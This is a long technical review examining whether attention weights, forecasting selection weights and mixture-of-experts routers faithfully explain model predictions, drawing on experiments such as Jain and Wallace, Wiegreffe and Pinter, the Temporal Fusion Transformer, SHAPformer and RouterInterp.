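| Dataset | LSTM, learned weights | LSTM, equal weights | Simple network, equal weights | Simple network, its own learned weights | Simple network, LSTM's weights | Simple network, adversary's weights |
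|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

On all four datasets, the simple network performed better with the LSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself. This shows that the LSTM's weights carry information about which words matter for the task.

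On IMDB, one adversary's attention differed from the original's by an average divergence of 0.405, while its predicted probabilities differed by only 0.014 on average and its F1 was 0.906. On the other three datasets, adversaries also reached a divergence above 0.4 with almost no loss of F1. Models that imitated the predictions with no reward for different attention had divergences of only 0.04 to 0.10. Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded that attention is fairly easy to manipulate on most of these datasets, but found that the per-text search had made it look considerably easier than it is.

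Wiegreffe and Pinter considered the last column of the table more important. The adversary's weights were poor guides for the simple network on every dataset except anaemia, where the adversary's attention stayed closer to the original's. On SST and IMDB, they were worse than equal weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter took this as evidence that ordinary training finds something meaningful that an adversary cannot easily replace.

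That is true of the words, but it does not settle whether the weights are faithful. At the λ used for that column, the IMDB adversary itself still reached an F1 of 0.905, while the simple network reached only 0.700 with the same weights. The difference must come largely from the LSTM, which can carry evidence from informative words to other positions, where the adversary's attention picks it up. The adversary's weights might then accurately record the positions it reads from, even though the words there are useless on their own. The simple network can test whether the weights mark informative words, but not whether the original model relied on those words.

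### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Jain and Wallace argued that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the same prediction, so a heatmap that highlights one of them is misleading. Wiegreffe and Pinter answered that attention provides *an* explanation, and that having another one does not make it false.

This answer is right if an explanation only has to give a sufficient reason for the prediction. If a review contains two damning sentences and either would be enough for a negative prediction, a heatmap that highlights only the first still shows a sufficient reason. Jain and Wallace allowed for this possibility, although they would want the model to highlight every such reason.

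People usually take a heatmap to show that the model made its prediction because it attended to a particular word. That is an effect claim about one trained model, and shuffling the weights tests it directly. If the prediction stays the same wherever the weight goes, then attending to "waste" made no difference, whether or not another trained model would attend elsewhere. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection that the weights belong to a jointly trained system does not affect this test. It counts against using the adversarial search as evidence about what other models would learn, which is a design claim.

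Part of their defence also relies on a weaker notion of explanation. They note that some researchers accept explanations that are plausible but not necessarily faithful, and that such explanations don't need to be unique. But they agree that uniqueness is a reasonable requirement if the aim is to understand how the model links its inputs to its output. Also, "was" is not really a rival explanation to "waste", because the vector at "was" contains information from the whole review. The adversarial weights show only that the output layer can get its answer from that position.

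### Should attention agree with gradients?

When two measures of importance disagree, either could be wrong. Jain and Wallace attributed the disagreement to attention because gradients and leave-one-out scores mostly agreed with each other more than either agreed with attention, by more than 0.2 in τ on average. They acknowledged that a long text contains many irrelevant words, whose essentially random ranking lowers τ, but noted that this should have affected all the comparisons.

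Later work weakened the case for agreement as a standard. The review *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) describes a comparison of attention with five established explanation methods, which agreed only slightly with attention or with one another. The researchers who ran it concluded that agreement between methods should not be a criterion. If they are right, a low correlation alone is weak evidence against attention as an explanation. The contrast between encoders is more informative because the datasets and measures were the same. It suggests that the attention weights ranked positions while the gradients ranked words.

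### Do tasks that hardly need attention count?

Wiegreffe and Pinter wanted to know whether attention can ever explain a prediction, so it made sense for them to drop the two news and discussion datasets. Someone interpreting a heatmap from a news classifier has a different question, for which those datasets are the relevant ones.

A model can depend on its attention weights for a task that a differently trained model solves without them. Wiegreffe and Pinter retrained the model with equal weights, so the rest of the network could adapt. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, set the weights equal after training. On the baseball and hockey posts, F1 then fell by 9.8 points out of 100 with one common form of attention and by 35.2 with another, compared with 0.8 points in the retraining experiment. The two papers' models were not identical, but the gap is large.

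Tutek and Šnajder also shuffled the attention weights of ordinary LSTM classifiers. With additive attention, which the 2019 dispute was mostly about, F1 fell by 3.9 points on news articles, 5.0 on SST, 13.4 on IMDB and 22.4 on anaemia records. On diabetes records it fell to zero. Shuffling attention makes little difference on many individual texts but a large difference on some datasets.

Classifying single texts may be an unfavourable task for attention. Bibal and colleagues discuss work in which attention over a single text behaved much like a gate, while changing the learned weights harmed performance far more in translation and in tasks that compare two texts. The 2019 results should not be applied to those tasks without new tests.

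### Highly weighted words that count against the prediction

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often the most heavily weighted input opposes the prediction, which a weight without a sign cannot reveal. They took the input x* with the largest weight, removed it, and calculated the change in the model's confidence in the class ŷ that it had originally predicted:

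ΔC = f(x)_ŷ − f(x without x*)_ŷ

If ΔC is negative, confidence rose after the removal, so the most heavily weighted input had been lowering the model's confidence in its prediction. Liu and colleagues call this a faithfulness violation. They averaged the results over three ways of removing a word: deleting it, setting its attention weight to zero, and replacing it with a neutral mask.

The word with the highest attention weight counted against the model's prediction in 31% of cases on Yelp reviews and 28% on news articles. One Yelp review praised "good service" but complained of "horrible garbage", and the model classified it as negative. Both phrases had high attention weights, but because the weights have no sign, they didn't show that the praise counted against the prediction. Multiplying each attention weight by its gradient, which can be positive or negative, reduced the rates to 2%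 and 3%.

Across all the models that were not transformers, including some that answer questions about images, the violation rate was 31% for attention and 43% for a random ranking. Attention was better than chance at finding inputs that support the prediction, though not by much. For the transformers, which Liu and colleagues tested only on questions about images, the rates were 45% and 47%. The test counts a tiny rise in confidence the same as a large one, so some violations may be trivial. A violation is also evidence only against the claim that a heavily weighted word supports the prediction, and the word could still matter in some other way. Heatmaps do not usually indicate which of these a large weight is meant to show, and most people probably assume support.

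Attention can also mislead by design, since developers can train a model so that its attention weights hide its reliance on an input.

### Training classifiers to have more faithful attention

If the encoder is the main problem, one remedy is to stop it from spreading the evidence around. Tutek and Šnajder began by rewriting the classifier's final score. Because the weights sum to 1,

w·(Σᵢ αᵢhᵢ) + b = Σᵢ αᵢ(w·hᵢ + b)

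The term in brackets on the right is the score the model would give if all the attention were on word i. If the words of a three-word text have scores of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, the predicted probability is between 0.87 and 0.89 whatever the weights are. If the scores are 0, 0 and 4, a weight of 0.5 on the third word gives a probability of 0.88, but a weight of 0.1 gives 0.60.

Ordinary classifiers were often closer to the first case. On news articles that the model classified correctly, putting all the attention on a single word gave the predicted class an average probability of 0.887. Nearly any word was enough, because the LSTM had copied information about the class to most positions.

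Tutek and Šnajder tried several changes to training that keep each position's vector close to its own word. One, called tying, adds a penalty on the distance between hᵢ and the vector of the original word. Another also trains the LSTM to predict masked words. Tying lowered the average from 0.887 to 0.615 and made predictions much more sensitive to the attention weights. With tying, shuffling the weights lowered F1 by 18.0 points on SST instead of 5.0, and by 43.3 on IMDB instead of 13.4. Tying lowered F1 with the weights intact by about one point.

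Tutek and Šnajder treated a larger drop in F1 as success, since it means that fewer alternative weights lead to the same prediction. A larger drop does show that the weights have more effect, but not that they rank the words correctly, because a model can depend heavily on its weights and still give a large one to a word with little influence. F1 can also fall sharply just because the altered model stops predicting one of the classes. In addition, they define faithful attention as attention on words that a human reader would judge relevant, which is closer to plausibility.

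In a preliminary experiment, they also gave the ordinary model three LSTM layers instead of one, and shuffling the attention weights on IMDB then lowered its score by only 1.4 points. If this holds more generally, attention weights in deeper classifiers deserve even less trust unless training prevents the mixing.

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, left the encoder unchanged and added a learned score s for each word in the vocabulary. Each word's score is the same wherever it appears, and the classifier uses Σᵢ hᵢαᵢsᵢ in place of Σᵢ hᵢαᵢ. They called this task-specific scaling. To evaluate it, they deleted words from the input text and measured how often deleting the top-ranked word changed the predicted class, and what fraction of the words they had to delete before it changed.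 The table shows results for the simplest version of the method, averaged over five datasets and five encoders, including BERT. All the models in the table use additive attention.

| Ranking of words | Class changes after deleting the top word, without scaling | With scaling | Fraction deleted before the class changes, without scaling | With scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 8.4% | 7.3% | 0.44 | 0.39 |
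| Attention weight × its gradient | 11.7% | 14.0% | 0.32 | 0.17 |

A faithful ranking should have a high percentage and a low fraction. By these measures, scaling clearly improved rankings that combined attention with its gradient. It hardly helped rankings based on attention weights alone, and made them slightly worse at finding the single most important word. This is probably because the network now multiplies each vector by αᵢsᵢ, so αᵢ is only part of the effective weight. The gradient with respect to αᵢ includes sᵢ, but an ordinary heatmap shows only αᵢ.

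### From heatmaps to interventions

The original dispute was never settled. *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (2025), a study of medical text classifiers, still describes the explanatory value of attention as a matter of debate. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence (AI) Analysis of Strongly Correlated Electrons* (2025) reports a consensus that attention is at least "an" explanation, a phrase from Wiegreffe and Pinter, but it is a physics paper describing another field in passing. Bibal and colleagues reviewed the literature and found no consensus. They considered how to evaluate faithfulness an open question.

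The way researchers use attention weights has changed more than their opinions about them. Those who use the weights now often test them on their own model or combine them with other methods. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) cites both sides of the dispute, agrees with Wiegreffe and Pinter, and then checks whether predictions change when the sentences with the most attention are removed. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) builds the weights into established explanation methods instead of presenting them alone.

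*CVTA* takes its test from Serrano and Smith and adds a useful control, masking the variables with the least attention, which barely changed the error. Its conclusion that the weights are faithful goes somewhat beyond this evidence. Serrano and Smith's classifiers might well have passed a comparison between the most and least attended items, since attention often beat a random order in their experiments too. Attention did badly there when compared with a better ranking.

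In language models, attention plots can fail to show even a large difference in behaviour. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) compared cases in which a model obeyed an instruction not to use a particular word with cases in which it used the word anyway. Among the prompts where most failures occurred, average attention on the forbidden word in the instruction was 0.012 when the model complied and 0.011 when it failed. Attention on the words "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. The paper cautions that attention weights show where a model routes information but do not directly show whether the model uses it. These figures are also averages over attention heads, which could hide a difference in one important head.

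Researchers can look for such a head by intervening on heads one at a time, setting a head's output to zero or to its average value and measuring what changes. Kadem and Zheng trace how these experiments replaced reading heatmaps in research on transformers. But removing a head, like deleting inputs, can put the model into an unfamiliar state. Other heads may also compensate for the loss, making an important head look dispensable. The intervention also removes everything the head contributes, including its value vectors, so a large effect shows that the head matters, but not that the words with the largest weights are the reason. To test that, researchers have to change only the attention weights inside the head, as the 2019 experiments did with a single attention layer.

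## Do the weights inside forecasting models point to the inputs that matter?

The weights in the Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT), a widely used forecasting network, seem more likely to show the reasons for its predictions than those in the text classifiers of 2019. Lim and colleagues designed the TFT partly so that its weights could be interpreted this way. One set of weights applies to named inputs, such as price or temperature, before any layer mixes information across days. The network also has only one attention layer, with a modification that makes the heads easier to interpret.

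### How the Temporal Fusion Transformer computes its weights

The TFT separates three kinds of input: fixed facts such as the store, series known only up to the present such as past sales, and series known in advance such as holiday dates. Each kind has its own variable selection network. For the past inputs, the selection weights v and the network's output at each time step are

v = softmax(S(ξ₁, …, ξₘ, c)), output = Σⱼ vⱼPⱼ(ξⱼ)

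Here ξⱼ is the vector for variable j, and c is a summary of the fixed facts. The small network S scores all the variables together. Before the weighting, each variable's vector passes through its own small network Pⱼ, which is the same at every time step.

Suppose a bottled-water forecasting model of this kind puts weights of 0.6 on past sales, 0.3 on temperature and 0.1 on a holiday flag. The flag can affect the forecast more than we would expect from its weight, because it is also an input to S. On a holiday, it might change the weight on past sales to 0.2 and the weight on temperature to 0.7, while its own stays at 0.1. Most of its effect would then come from changing those two weights.

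Each Pⱼ ends with a normalisation step that gives the entries of the vector a standard mean and spread. This makes it harder for the network to offset a small weight with a large signal, but the network can still do so because the usual version of the step then rescales and shifts the entries by learned amounts, which can differ between variables. Normalisation also gives an uninformative variable a vector of ordinary size. If that vector is nearly the same every day, a large weight on it adds little more than a constant.

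An LSTM then reads the combined vectors in order, and the attention layer mixes the results across time steps. In an ordinary transformer, each head has its own value vectors, so the same weight in two heads multiplies two different things. Averaging the weights over the heads would describe nothing that the layer computes. Lim and colleagues therefore made all H heads share one set of value vectors uₙ and averaged the heads' outputs:

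output = (1/H) Σₕ Σₙ αₙ⁽ʰ⁾uₙ = Σₙ ᾱₙuₙ

Suppose two attention heads share the values u₁ and u₂ for two days. If one head gives them weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and the other gives them 0.4 and 0.6, averaging the heads produces exactly 0.6u₁ + 0.4u₂, so the averaged weights are the ones the layer applies. However, the LSTM has already put information from earlier days into each uₙ, and a gated path also carries the LSTM's output around the attention layer.

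### From daily weights to a ranking of inputs

The TFT produces new selection weights for every time step of every forecast. To get a single ranking, Lim and colleagues took the median of each variable's weights over the test set, along with the 10th and 90th percentiles. Other users take the mean. On sales data from the grocery chain Favorita, past sales came first among the past inputs, with a median weight of 0.324, and national holidays second, with 0.138. Among the future inputs, national holidays had a median weight of 0.220 and promotions 0.170. Lim and colleagues supported the ranking mainly by saying it made intuitive sense.

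The softmax makes the weights on past and future inputs sum to 1 separately, so the 0.324 for past sales and the 0.220 for future holidays can't be compared directly. In three of the paper's four datasets, the model had only one fixed fact about each series, so its weight was 1.000 and would have been even if the fact were useless. A median weight can also hide a lot of variation. In a model of stock-market volatility, the day of the month had a median weight of 0.635 among the future inputs, but the 10th percentile was 0.069 and the 90th was 0.913.

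In the grocery model, the day of the week had the smallest weight of any past input, at 0.007. But the model's attention weights showed a weekly pattern, so it probably used the weekly cycle in sales. It could do this by attending to data from seven days earlier, without a label for the day. The small weight may correctly reflect how little the model used the label, but a manager could wrongly conclude from it that weekdays don't matter.

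Lim and colleagues also retrained the network with selection weights that stayed the same for every input. The loss on its 90th-percentile forecasts rose by about 4% on average. Computing the weights separately for each input seems to improve accuracy, but we can't infer from this whether the size of a weight matches a variable's importance.

### A comparison with known importances

Researchers can check a ranking directly only if they know the true importances in the data. Hertel, Pütz and colleagues (2026) built such a dataset for *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers*. Each of its 120,000 samples contains two weeks of artificial hourly electricity load, and the models must forecast the second week. The load follows a daily curve that flattens at weekends and on holidays. The month shifts it slightly, and temperature scales it up or down. The models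 also receive two series of pure noise.

Hertel and colleagues defined the true importances by applying SHAP to the program that generated the data instead of to a trained model. SHAP averages a feature's effect over subsets of the other features. When a subset left out an input, they redrew that input 1,000 times and averaged the resulting loads. They did not redraw anything that could be inferred from the remaining inputs, such as the hour and the day when the past week's load was included. Each input's importance was its share of the total absolute SHAP value.

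Their own model, SHAPformer, is a transformer that can forecast from any subset of its inputs. Common SHAP methods replace the left-out inputs with values from other samples, which is slow and can create impossible weeks in which Friday noon follows Monday midnight. SHAPformer instead switches an input off by setting its attention score to minus infinity before the softmax. This makes its weight exactly zero, so later layers receive nothing from it. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, switching off the first input changes the weights from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0, 0.73 and 0.27.

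During training, each day of past load and each of the other input series has a 50% chance of being switched off, so the model learns to forecast from whatever remains. To explain a forecast, the model runs on all 2¹³ = 8,192 subsets of the seven past days and six other inputs, and the differences between the resulting forecasts give exact SHAP values. The calculation first treats the past week as a single input and then divides its share among the seven days. An explanation takes less than a second on real data, but training takes two to thirteen times as long as for the TFT or a standard transformer.

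Hertel and colleagues compared SHAPformer with the TFT's built-in weights and with three SHAP methods applied to a standard transformer. They also trained each model five times from different random starting values, on load data from a German grid operator and on electricity prices. The table shows the average error on the artificial data and the average standard deviation across the five runs, all in percentage points of importance.

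| Source of the importances | Error, artificial data | Variation between runs, load | Variation between runs, prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFT, selection weights | 8.04 | 5.57 | 5.39 |
| Standard transformer, KernelSHAP | 11.09 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Standard transformer, PermutationSHAP | 7.98 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Standard transformer, WindowSHAP | 5.41 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| SHAPformer | 1.64 | 1.60 | 1.82 |

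The artificial data have eight inputs, so the average true importance is 12.5 points, and an error of 8.04 is large. The TFT ranks past and future inputs separately, which makes comparison difficult, but neither ranking resembled the true one, nor did a linear combination of the two. The selection weights also gave some importance to the noise. Still, PermutationSHAP, an established method, was off by almost as much as the TFT's weights, and KernelSHAP was off by more.

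The main caveat is that the true importances describe the program that generated the data, and a trained model may have learned something else. A network could infer the hour from the shape of the past load and largely ignore the hour input. An accurate reading of its weights would then count as an error. Hertel and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and accurate forecasts do not rule it out. On the artificial data, the TFT and the standard transformer both had an error of 0.059, and SHAPformer had 0.060. On the real load data, SHAPformer relied most on past load, while an equally accurate standard transformer relied more on the hour and the day of the week, according to the SHAP methods. Hertel and colleagues consider both reasonable ways to forecast.

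The benchmark also favours SHAPformer, because the true importances depend on the expected load given some of the inputs. SHAPformer learns to forecast something close to that by training with random gaps in its inputs, whereas the TFT's training doesn't push its selection weights towards such a quantity. I therefore take the gap between 8.04 and 1.64 as good evidence that selection weights are a poor guide to which inputs matter in the data, but weaker evidence that they are a poor guide to which inputs the TFT relies on.

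The variation between runs does not depend on this benchmark. With seven inputs, the average importance is about 14 points, so a standard deviation above 5 points is enough to reorder many rankings. Some of the variation may reflect real differences between the trained networks, since the TFT's accuracy on the load data also varied more between runs. In that case, the weights could be faithful to five networks that work differently. A company that retrains its model every month would still see its list of main drivers change even when the market had not.

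### Removing inputs from a building's load forecast

In *Interpretable Short-Term Electric Load Forecasting*, Nicola, Ghione and colleagues (2026) tested a TFT's input ranking by removing inputs. Their model forecasts the next day's hourly electricity use in a department building at the University of Palermo. They developed it on three years of data, tested it on a fourth, and averaged the selection weights over the test year to rank the inputs. Past load ranked first, solar irradiance ranked highest among the weather variables, and the day of the week ranked above the month.

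They then removed inputs one at a time, from smallest weight to largest, and retrained the TFT after each removal. They always kept the day of the week and the month because these are easy to obtain. The error jumped when they removed past load, but otherwise it did not track the total weight removed. It should have risen roughly in proportion to that total if the weights measured what each input adds to accuracy. Nicola and colleagues suggest that past load and the calendar might be enough for a simpler model with similar accuracy. They also cite earlier work in which the TFT's built-in importances conflicted with permutation importance, which shuffles one input's values and measures the rise in error. They consider their own results consistent with that work.

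The ranking was therefore right about the most important input but of little use for the rest. The original model may still have relied on the weather variables, however. Past load already reflects recent weather, so a model retrained without a weather series can recover much of the lost information. The inputs were also removed cumulatively, always starting from the bottom of the ranking, so the experiment did not test the removal of solar irradiance alone.

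A ranking also covers only the inputs a model has. Nicola and colleagues trained a second version with a holiday flag, and its error was above the yearly average on 15 of 52 holidays, down from 32. The first model's selection weights could not have shown that it lacked a useful input.

The attention weights in the Palermo model peaked around 11:00 to 12:00 on past days, whichever hour of the next day the model was forecasting. Nicola and colleagues suggest that attention helps estimate the height of the daily peak, and that later layers adjust the forecast to the hour. This hypothesis is plausible, but removing inputs did not test it.

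### Forecasting without attention

Many forecasting transformers have no variable selection weights, so attention is the obvious thing to plot. PatchTST, one of the best known, cuts each series into patches of, for example, 16 hours and treats each patch as a token. Attention mixes the patches, a feed-forward network processes each patch separately, and a final linear layer combines all the patches to produce the forecast. Every patch can therefore affect the forecast without going through attention.

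Liang, Zhu and Sun (2025), in *Why Attention Fails*, trained versions of PatchTST with other numbers in place of the attention weights. On ETTh1, a standard set of hourly readings from an electricity transformer, they report these mean squared errors for 96-hour forecasts:

| Attention weights | Error |
|---|---|
| Learned as usual | 0.404 |
| Each patch attends only to itself (identity matrix) | 0.381 |
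| All zero | 0.384 |
| Equal on all patches | 0.392 |

Replacing attention in PatchTST probably made little difference to its forecasts, and the paper reports the same for most of the other models and datasets it tested. The PatchTST results, taken at face value, show that attention made the forecasts slightly worse, but the paper lists exactly the same results for another model, iTransformer, so one set is probably mislabelled. In a separate experiment, the paper also gives ordinary PatchTST an error of 0.383 on ETTh1, which would make the replacements about as good as the original.

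One exception was Timer, a large forecasting model pretrained on many series. Setting its attention weights to zero raised the error from 0.133 to 0.154 on electricity consumption and from 0.350 to 0.394 on road traffic. Replacing them with equal weights raised the errors only to 0.135 and 0.358. The forecasts evidently depended on combining tokens, but hardly on the weights used to combine them. A plot of the learned weights could therefore show a sensible daily pattern that hardly affected the forecasts.

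The TFT seems to depend on its attention more. When Lim and colleagues retrained it with a fixed, learned matrix in place of attention, the loss on its 90th-percentile forecasts rose by more than 6% on average. They kept the settings tuned for the full model, which may have put the altered one at a disadvantage.

Liang and colleagues also created an artificial series in which the size of each event depended on the size of the previous one. A good forecaster would use the latest event to predict the size of the next. PatchTST gave patches with events about the same attention as patches without them, and often predicted the wrong size. Here the attention weights were a fair sign that the model had not learned the rule.

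*Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (Kim and Kim, 2026) appears to find the opposite. Setting the output of attention to zero in trained PatchTST models raised the error on all eight datasets. The average error rose by 14.4%, and the error on ETTm2, another set of electrical transformer readings, rose by 11.4%. But when the models were trained without attention from the start, their average error was only 2.0% higher than the full model's, and the error on any one dataset was at most 5.4% higher.

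### Removal before and after training

Removing attention after training shows how much that particular network relies on it, so the experiment bears on the effect claim. Removing it before training instead shows whether other networks of the same design could learn to forecast accurately without it.

Suppose one layer of the bottled-water model adds 50 cases to every forecast and a later layer subtracts 50. The first layer carries no information about any particular day, but deleting it from the trained model makes every forecast 50 cases too low. A model trained without that layer would not learn to subtract 50 and would be just as accurate.

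Something like this may explain part of the 14.4%. Kim and Kim measured how well a simple linear readout could recover properties of a patch, such as its volatility, before and after each component. On ETTm2, attention added almost nothing to what the readout could recover, yet removing it from the trained models made their forecasts noticeably worse. They point out that the later layers had only been trained with attention's output present, and they think attention may also have supplied something they did not measure. Replacing a component's output with its average, instead of zero, helps separate these explanations. In the bottled-water example, this would keep the 50 cases and leave every forecast unchanged.

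Retraining avoids this problem, but the retrained network is a different model and may reach the same accuracy in a different way. A small drop in accuracy after retraining is therefore weak evidence that the original model did not use the removed part. This applies to both the weather variables in Palermo and the attention in PatchTST.

Setting attention's output to zero does not test the weights on their own. Liang and colleagues came closer in an experiment on a trained model, where they replaced the weights with

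(1 − λ) × softmax(scores + noise) + λ/T

where T is the number of tokens. At λ = 1, nothing remains of the learned weights and every token counts equally. The error barely changed at any setting, whereas similar disturbances to the feed-forward network did a lot of damage. Together with Kim and Kim's result, this suggests that such forecasters may rely on attention's output without relying much on its particular weights. The two papers did not test the same trained models, so this is only a tentative way to reconcile them.

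The importance of attention also depends on what it combines. PatchTST's attention combines stretches of time, while iTransformer's combines variables, because each token is the recent history of a whole variable. Kim and Kim found that removing attention from trained models hurt performance 0.45 times as much as removing the feed-forward networks in PatchTST, but 1.32 times as much in iTransformer. A result about attention across time should therefore be tested again before it is applied to attention across variables.

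### Masking the weights in CVTA

The masking test in *CVTA* is more favourable to attention weights. The model keeps each variable's latest value, the time since its measurement and its recent slope. To forecast one variable, it attends across all the variables, once for their values and once for their slopes, and adds both results to that variable's latest value. On Physionet, a hospital dataset with 37 variables, masking the three variables with the largest weights raised the mean squared error by 0.0417, while masking the three with the smallest changed it by about −0.00001.

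The size of the increase is hard to judge because the paper lists the model's normal Physionet error as 0.226 hundredths, and it is unclear whether the increase is also in hundredths. If it is, the error rose by about 18%. If it is in plain units, the increase is about 18 times the normal error. Either increase would be far larger than the effect of masking the least attended variables.

But clinicians measure many of these variables only occasionally. If the variables that received the least attention often had no recent measurement, masking them would barely affect the forecasts under almost any sensible weighting. The test also used only Physionet, while the paper's clinical interpretations come from MIMIC-III, a different dataset with 96 variables.

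The model's equations limit those interpretations further. For a given pair of variables, the attention scores depend on how long before the forecast time the source variable was last measured and on whether enough measurements exist, but not on the measured values. Two patients with blood tests at the same times get identical attention weights, even if one has a dangerously high lactate level and the other is healthy. The values enter only through the vectors that the weights multiply. It could therefore be faithful to say that the model draws on recent lactate measurements to forecast pH, but not that it attends to lactate because the level is high.

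*CVTA* also includes a gate, much like the one in the bottled-water model, that blends CVTA's forecast with that of a larger model with a longer memory. On Physionet, CVTA's average share of the blend was between 0.30 and 0.50, and it fell as the forecasts reached further ahead, by 28% with one larger model and 9.4% with another. This fits separate results in which CVTA alone performed best relative to other models at short horizons. Both models' outputs are in the same units, but the models are trained together, so neither output has to be a good forecast by itself. Holding the gate at its average would show whether the change in CVTA's share affects accuracy.

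## Do routers and attention heads in language models follow rules that can be stated simply?

In a forecasting model, a weight often applies to a named variable, such as price or temperature. The experts in a language model are identified only by number, and a plot of a head's attention shows its weights on only one text. To interpret an expert or a head, researchers have to propose a rule, such as "expert 7 handles medical text" or "this head attends to the previous word". They can test the rule's predictions on any text the model could read, so they can check it more thoroughly than they can check a single plot.

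### Does each expert handle one subject?

Mixture-of-experts models perform well even though they run only a few experts for each token. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) argue that each expert handles a collection of unrelated narrow topics. They found one expert, for example, that responded to C++ preprocessor commands and also to herbs and spices. Models typically have between 8 and 128 experts per layer, and text contains far more narrow topics than that, so every expert has to take several. An appealing alternative explanation is that each expert handles one subject, such as medicine or mathematics. A medical expert would also cover several narrow topics, such as anatomy, diseases and surgical procedures, but those topics would be related.

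The penalty for uneven use of experts discourages specialisation by subject. Suppose a training batch consists of four long court judgments, and a layer sends each token to one of 32 experts. If one expert handled all legal text, it would receive nearly every token, and the penalty would be close to its maximum. The router can reduce the penalty only by spreading legal tokens over many experts.

This argument assumes that a batch covers few subjects. OLMoE, one of the two models that Lasy and colleagues studied, trained on batches of 4 million tokens, which probably covered many subjects. OpenAI has not reported the batch size for the other model, gpt-oss-20b. The argument may still apply if developers compute the penalty on small parts of each batch. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) cites earlier work in which doing so removed specialisation by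 topic.

Wang and colleagues also offer a possible explanation in terms of the model's internal vectors. Write the vector of token i as hᵢ = μ + ξᵢ, where μ is the part that all tokens in the batch share. If P is the router's matrix, the scores are

Phᵢ = Pμ + Pξᵢ

If Pμ favours a few experts, it pushes every token towards them. In a simplified setting, Wang and colleagues proved that balancing the load forces Pμ to be nearly the same number for every expert. Adding the same number to every score does not change a softmax, so whatever the tokens have in common has almost no effect on the routing. In a batch of court judgments, that could include their legal subject matter. In gpt-oss-20b, the router suppressed the shared direction in deeper layers, where the tokens' vectors were most alike. Wang and colleagues saw no such pattern in a model trained without the load-balancing penalty.

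Lasy and colleagues tested directly whether the experts in gpt-oss-20b specialise by subject. They ran about 10 million tokens from 16 parts of the Pile, a large text collection, through the model. For each expert, they divided the share of its tokens that came from one part, such as code or medical papers, by that part's share of all tokens. If experts specialised in these parts, most ratios would be near 0 and a few would be far above 1. Most were close to 1, although a few experts strongly preferred a source such as GitHub. This agrees with an earlier analysis of Mixtral. The result does not rule out specialisation in subjects that cut across the Pile's divisions, which reflect where a text came from.

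### Explaining experts with many features

Lasy and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find narrower topics. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's internal vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of the features correspond to something recognisable, such as the names of electronic components. The dictionaries for gpt-oss-20b had 131,072 features, with about 64 or 128 active on each token.

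Lasy and colleagues next look for the features that lead the router to select a given expert. They start from the expert's margin, its router score minus the score it has to beat. Because gpt-oss-20b selects four experts per token, the score to beat is the fourth-highest among the other experts. If the other experts' highest scores are 3.1, 2.8, 2.5 and 2.2, and the expert's own score is 2.4, its margin is 0.2 and the router selects it. The researchers then use gradients to estimate how much the margin would fall without each feature. If removing the "electronic components" feature would lower the margin by 0.3, the router would no longer select the expert. The most useful features raise the margin much more on tokens that go to the expert than on other tokens.

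For each expert, Lasy and colleagues took the 20 best features, had a language model describe them, and sorted the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters. An expert's features should all fall into one cluster if it handled a single subject, and into about 16.6 clusters by chance if they were unrelated. Each expert's features fell into an average of 11.3 clusters in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in the last layer of OLMoE.

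One cluster per expert is a strict standard, because a broad subject such as medicine might cover several. But dividing 50 clusters evenly among the 32 experts of gpt-oss-20b would give each expert only one or two, so a count of 11 is still hard to reconcile with one subject per expert. The count is also clearly below the chance level, which means an expert's features are somewhat related. However, the count treats all 20 features equally, so a few related ones could still account for most of the tokens an expert receives.

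To explain when a router selects an expert, Lasy and colleagues collected two sets of passages for each of the expert's 45 best features. The feature was active in both sets, but the router sent the token to the expert in only one. Claude Sonnet 5 compared the sets and wrote a single description for the expert. For an expert in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, the description covered bruises and other injuries, code and technical writing, the endings of brand names, and electronic components.

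A second language model then used each description to classify 100 new passages with certain tokens highlighted. In 15 passages, the highlighted tokens had gone to the expert. In the other 85, no tokens had gone to the expert, and the highlights were random. The explanation score is the F1 score of these classifications.

| Basis for the prediction, gpt-oss-20b | F1 |
|---|---|
| Answering "yes" for every passage | 0.26 |
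| List of the tokens that most often went to the expert | 0.30 |
| Description based on whole passages, without features | 0.42 |
| RouterInterp description | 0.49 |

On OLMoE, RouterInterp scored 0.60 and the token list 0.34. These are improvements, but 0.49 is still a low score. With one of the two feature dictionaries, precision was 0.47, so more than half of the passages that seemed to fit a description contained no token routed to the expert. Errors by the second language model probably don't explain this, because its judgments matched those of human raters on 86% of a sample of 150 passages, while the raters agreed with each other on 81%.

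A simple classifier that used the features directly reached an F1 of 0.73 in layer 12, although it predicted the routing of single tokens, so the scores are not strictly comparable. The features seem to contain much information that a readable description loses. Going from 25 features to 45 made the descriptions about 90 tokens longer but raised the score by only about 0.03.

### Routing follows internal vectors

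Wang and colleagues doubt that routing has to match human categories at all. The router only multiplies a token's vector by a matrix, so

‖Phᵢ − Phⱼ‖ ≤ ‖P‖ × ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖

where ‖P‖ is the most that P can stretch any vector. Two tokens with nearly the same vector therefore get nearly the same scores, and usually the same experts. Wang and colleagues proved a tighter version that concentrates on the directions in which the vectors vary most.

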